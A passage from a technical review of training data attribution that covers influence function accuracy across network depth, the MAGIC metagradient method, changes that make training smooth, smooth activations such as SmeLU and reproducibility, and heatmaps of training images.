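| LeNet, MNIST | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
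| ResNet-50, MNIST | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small network has 2,600 parameters. Accuracy was mostly lower in deeper networks and depended heavily on the test image. Weight decay helped on MNIST but not consistently on CIFAR-10, where VGG13 and ResNet-18 did better without it.

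Kinks don't seem to be the main cause of these failures. Basu and colleagues repeated the Iris experiments with tanh, a smooth activation. Estimates got worse with depth for both activations, and both needed weight decay. They also remark that some ReLU networks gave high-quality estimates, and they leave the effect of the number of linear regions to future work. Tanh also differs from ReLU in that it flattens out on both sides, so a comparison with softplus would be more informative.

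On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15, but the measured effects were also unreliable. Two more passes through the training set, with no examples removed, changed the loss on one test image by 0.68. The effect of removing a single photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to stand out from changes of that size.

### A second look at the same experiments

Epifano and colleagues suspected that random variation explained part of these results. They trained each Iris network 50 times and found that depth and width had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy of the estimates, though weight decay still improved it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, the estimates became much less accurate as networks grew, as Basu and colleagues had found.

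They also criticise how researchers check the estimates. They show two cases with a rank correlation of about 0.85. In one, the estimated effects match the actual ones apart from scale, and in the other they deviate widely. When they continued training from the finished network, the test loss settled smoothly for an Iris network but jumped about for an MNIST network, which suggests that the MNIST network had left the minimum that the formula describes.

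These are good reasons to distrust some of the low correlations, but the Iris result is weaker evidence about depth than it seems. Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. The features it receives stay fixed, so the problem is a logistic regression, whose loss is smooth and convex in its parameters however many layers come before it. Basu and colleagues define influence over all the parameters, so depth could make the estimates less accurate in more ways.

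### Differentiating through the whole of training

Influence functions run into trouble partly because they replace training with a formula for its endpoint. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, differentiate the training process itself. They multiply the loss of each training example i by a data weight wᵢ, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is left out. Let F(w) be the loss on one test example after training with data weights w. MAGIC computes the exact gradient of F at the point where all data weights are 1, and predicts

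F(w) ≈ F(1) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) · ∂F/∂wᵢ

If the derivatives for two examples are 0.02 and −0.05, removing both should change the test loss by −0.02 + 0.05 = 0.03. To get these derivatives, the method works backwards from the finished network through every training step and adds up each data weight's contribution. Training doesn't have to reach a minimum, and the method doesn't need an inverse Hessian. Storing every intermediate network would take too much space, so the method stores a few and recomputes the others by repeating parts of the training.

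Ilyas and Engstrom ask how a particular network would have turned out with different training data. This question only makes sense if training is repeatable, so they fix the initial parameters and the order of the data. Most earlier methods instead predict the average over many training runs. K and Søgaard's experiments showed that the ranking of examples can change considerably between runs, so the result for one network can differ from the average.

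Ilyas and Engstrom call a learning algorithm smooth if small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the gradient of F. If reducing an example's weight by 1% raises the test loss by 0.001, reducing it by 2% should raise the loss by about 0.002. If the loss falls instead, the derivative is correct at one point but can't be used to predict the effect of removing an example.

A smooth activation doesn't guarantee a smooth learning algorithm. Suppose each training step enlarges a small difference between two sets of parameters by 1%. At that rate, the difference would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. Long before that, the two networks may be too far apart for a straight-line prediction to hold, even if each step is smooth.

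### How accurate MAGIC is

To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses. They compared MAGIC with TRAK, which uses compressed gradients, and EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian for an influence function.

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the two earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change, whereas the earlier methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC was less accurate when 20% of the data was removed, because its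 linear approximation fits less well for larger changes to the data.

This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than whether the top-ranked training image has the same label as the test image. The test somewhat favours MAGIC because the other two methods were designed to predict averages over training runs, but the gap is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it. The test also uses random groups of examples, so it doesn't directly show how well MAGIC estimates the effect of a single example.

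The calculation takes three to five times as long as training the network and must be repeated for each test example. Explaining one prediction by the CIFAR-10 network takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower for one prediction, but their computing time hardly grows with the number of predictions, so they are faster for explaining thousands.

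### Which changes make training smooth

Standard training is often not smooth enough. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) developed the algorithm that MAGIC uses. It often returned infinite derivatives for standard training routines, so they looked for changes that would make training smoother.

The smoothness test uses three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small change to the data and one with twice that change. It measures whether the second half of the change moves each parameter in the same direction as the first half. Agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, and the score is the average, weighted by how far each parameter ends up from its value in the first run. If one parameter goes from 0 to 1 to 2 across the three runs and another goes from 0 to −0.5 to 0.5, the score is (2 − 0.5)/2.5 = 0.6.

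Applying this test to ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images, Engstrom and colleagues found that these choices affected smoothness:

- the batch size
- the width of the network, with wider networks being smoother
- batch normalization before the activation function instead of after it
- scaling down the output of the last layer

The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones. The paper doesn't discuss the activation function as a factor in this comparison. Its settings for a later experiment combine GELU with average pooling, batch normalization before the activation and a scaled-down output. The MAGIC paper's settings for ResNet-9 don't list an activation function. Neither paper measures the effect of GELU alone, so their results can't be credited to smooth activations.

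Some of the other changes do remove kinks. Max pooling passes on the largest of several neighbouring values, so its gradient jumps when a different value becomes the largest. Engstrom and colleagues replaced it with average pooling, and Ilyas and Engstrom used log-sum-exp pooling, a smooth approximation to the maximum. Softplus with β = 1 is the log-sum-exp of 0 and z, so log-sum-exp pooling smooths max pooling in the same way that softplus smooths ReLU.

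The Adam optimizer can also cause trouble, regardless of the network's architecture. It divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so the derivative of a training step can become extremely large for parameters with tiny gradients. Both groups added a small constant under the root. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, which Ilyas and Engstrom used for Gemma-2B, the slope at zero is 500. Learning rates that were much too high or too low also made training less smooth.

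These changes help a developer who is about to train a model, but they can't produce an accurate attribution for an existing model whose training was not smooth. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and apply MAGIC only to the steps after that, but this ignores the influence of the data used in the first steps.

Results from a smooth training procedure can partly carry over to a standard one. Engstrom and colleagues used their derivatives to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images in order to lower a network's accuracy. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78% under the smooth procedure and from 92.8% to 82.6% under a standard one. The derivatives therefore contained information about standard training too, but the experiment does not show that a ranking of ordinary examples would stay the same.

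### Smooth activations and agreement between training runs

Shamir, Lin and Coviello (2020) provide more direct evidence about activations in *Smooth Activations and Reproducibility in Deep Networks*. They trained supposedly identical models and measured how much the models' predictions differed. They argue that a sudden jump in ReLU's gradient can lock a unit into one state early in training. Other units then have to compensate, so small differences in the order of the data can lead to different solutions.

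SmeLU is 0 for inputs z below −β, equal to z above β, and (z + β)²/(4β) in between. Its slope rises linearly from 0 to 1 between −β and β. A larger β widens this transition, whereas in softplus a larger β narrows it.

The table shows some of their results for Criteo, a public dataset for predicting clicks on advertisements, with 37 million training examples. They trained 40 models per setting. AUC is the probability that the model scores a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. The last column is the average difference between one model's prediction and the mean of all 40, relative to that mean. Swish with β = 1 is SiLU.

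| Activation | AUC | Relative prediction difference |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.781 | 36.3% |
| SmeLU, β = 1 | 0.783 | 30.5% |
| SmeLU, β = 2.5 | 0.787 | 22.5% |
| Swish, β = 1 | 0.766 | 45.3% |
| Swish, β = 4 | 0.760 | 39.5% |

SmeLU cut the disagreement by more than a third and slightly improved accuracy. Swish, though smooth, did worse than ReLU on both measures at every setting Shamir and colleagues tried on this dataset. On a much larger private dataset, Swish, GELU and SmeLU all gave less disagreement than ReLU, whose predictions differed by over 10%. Smooth activations lost some of their advantage there without weight normalization, which fits the earlier finding that large weights can make a smooth bend sharp again.

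Better agreement between training runs could make attribution more reliable. If retraining on the same data changes the predictions less, the effect of removing an example is easier to measure, and rankings might vary less from run to run. But Shamir and colleagues measured only predictions. Two networks can agree on every prediction and still have different parameter gradients, or make the same prediction because of different training examples. Agreement between runs also doesn't establish smoothness in MAGIC's sense, which concerns changes in the data weights with the starting point and data order fixed.

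### Heatmaps of training images

Some methods combine feature attribution with training data attribution. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a method for finding the part of a training image that matters for a particular prediction. The method differentiates the Grad-Cos score between the training image and the test image with respect to the training image's pixels, which produces a heatmap of the training image.

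The paper's main experiments use a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects. The maps tended to highlight the object that the training image shared with the test image. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. The maps therefore depend on the test image, as they should, although a few selected pictures can't show how often this happens.

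The paper still smooths these maps with SmoothGrad. It notes that ReLU's non-differentiable points have measure zero, so a randomly chosen input almost never falls on one. But these kinks cause bigger problems here than in an ordinary saliency map, because gradient similarity is already computed from gradients. The score itself can jump at a kink, and its derivative doesn't reflect the jump.

In the one-unit network from the first section, with w = 2, b = −1 and v = 3, a tiny change in a training input can change its score sharply. Suppose the test case is x = 1 and, for simplicity, the score is the dot product. A training input just below x = 0.5 scores 0 because the unit is off, while one just above scores 13.5. The score's derivative with respect to the training input is 0 below that point and 11 above it, so the jump can't be detected from either value.

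Averaging the derivative over noisy copies of the input still misses the jump in the score. At x = 0.5, with a noise level of 0.1, the average is 5.5. Blurring the score itself with the same noise spreads the jump over a range of inputs and gives a slope of about 59 at the same point. For an ordinary saliency map, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred function, but this doesn't hold for a score that jumps. With softplus, the score would be continuous and the two calculations would agree, although a sharp bend would need many noisy copies to average accurately.
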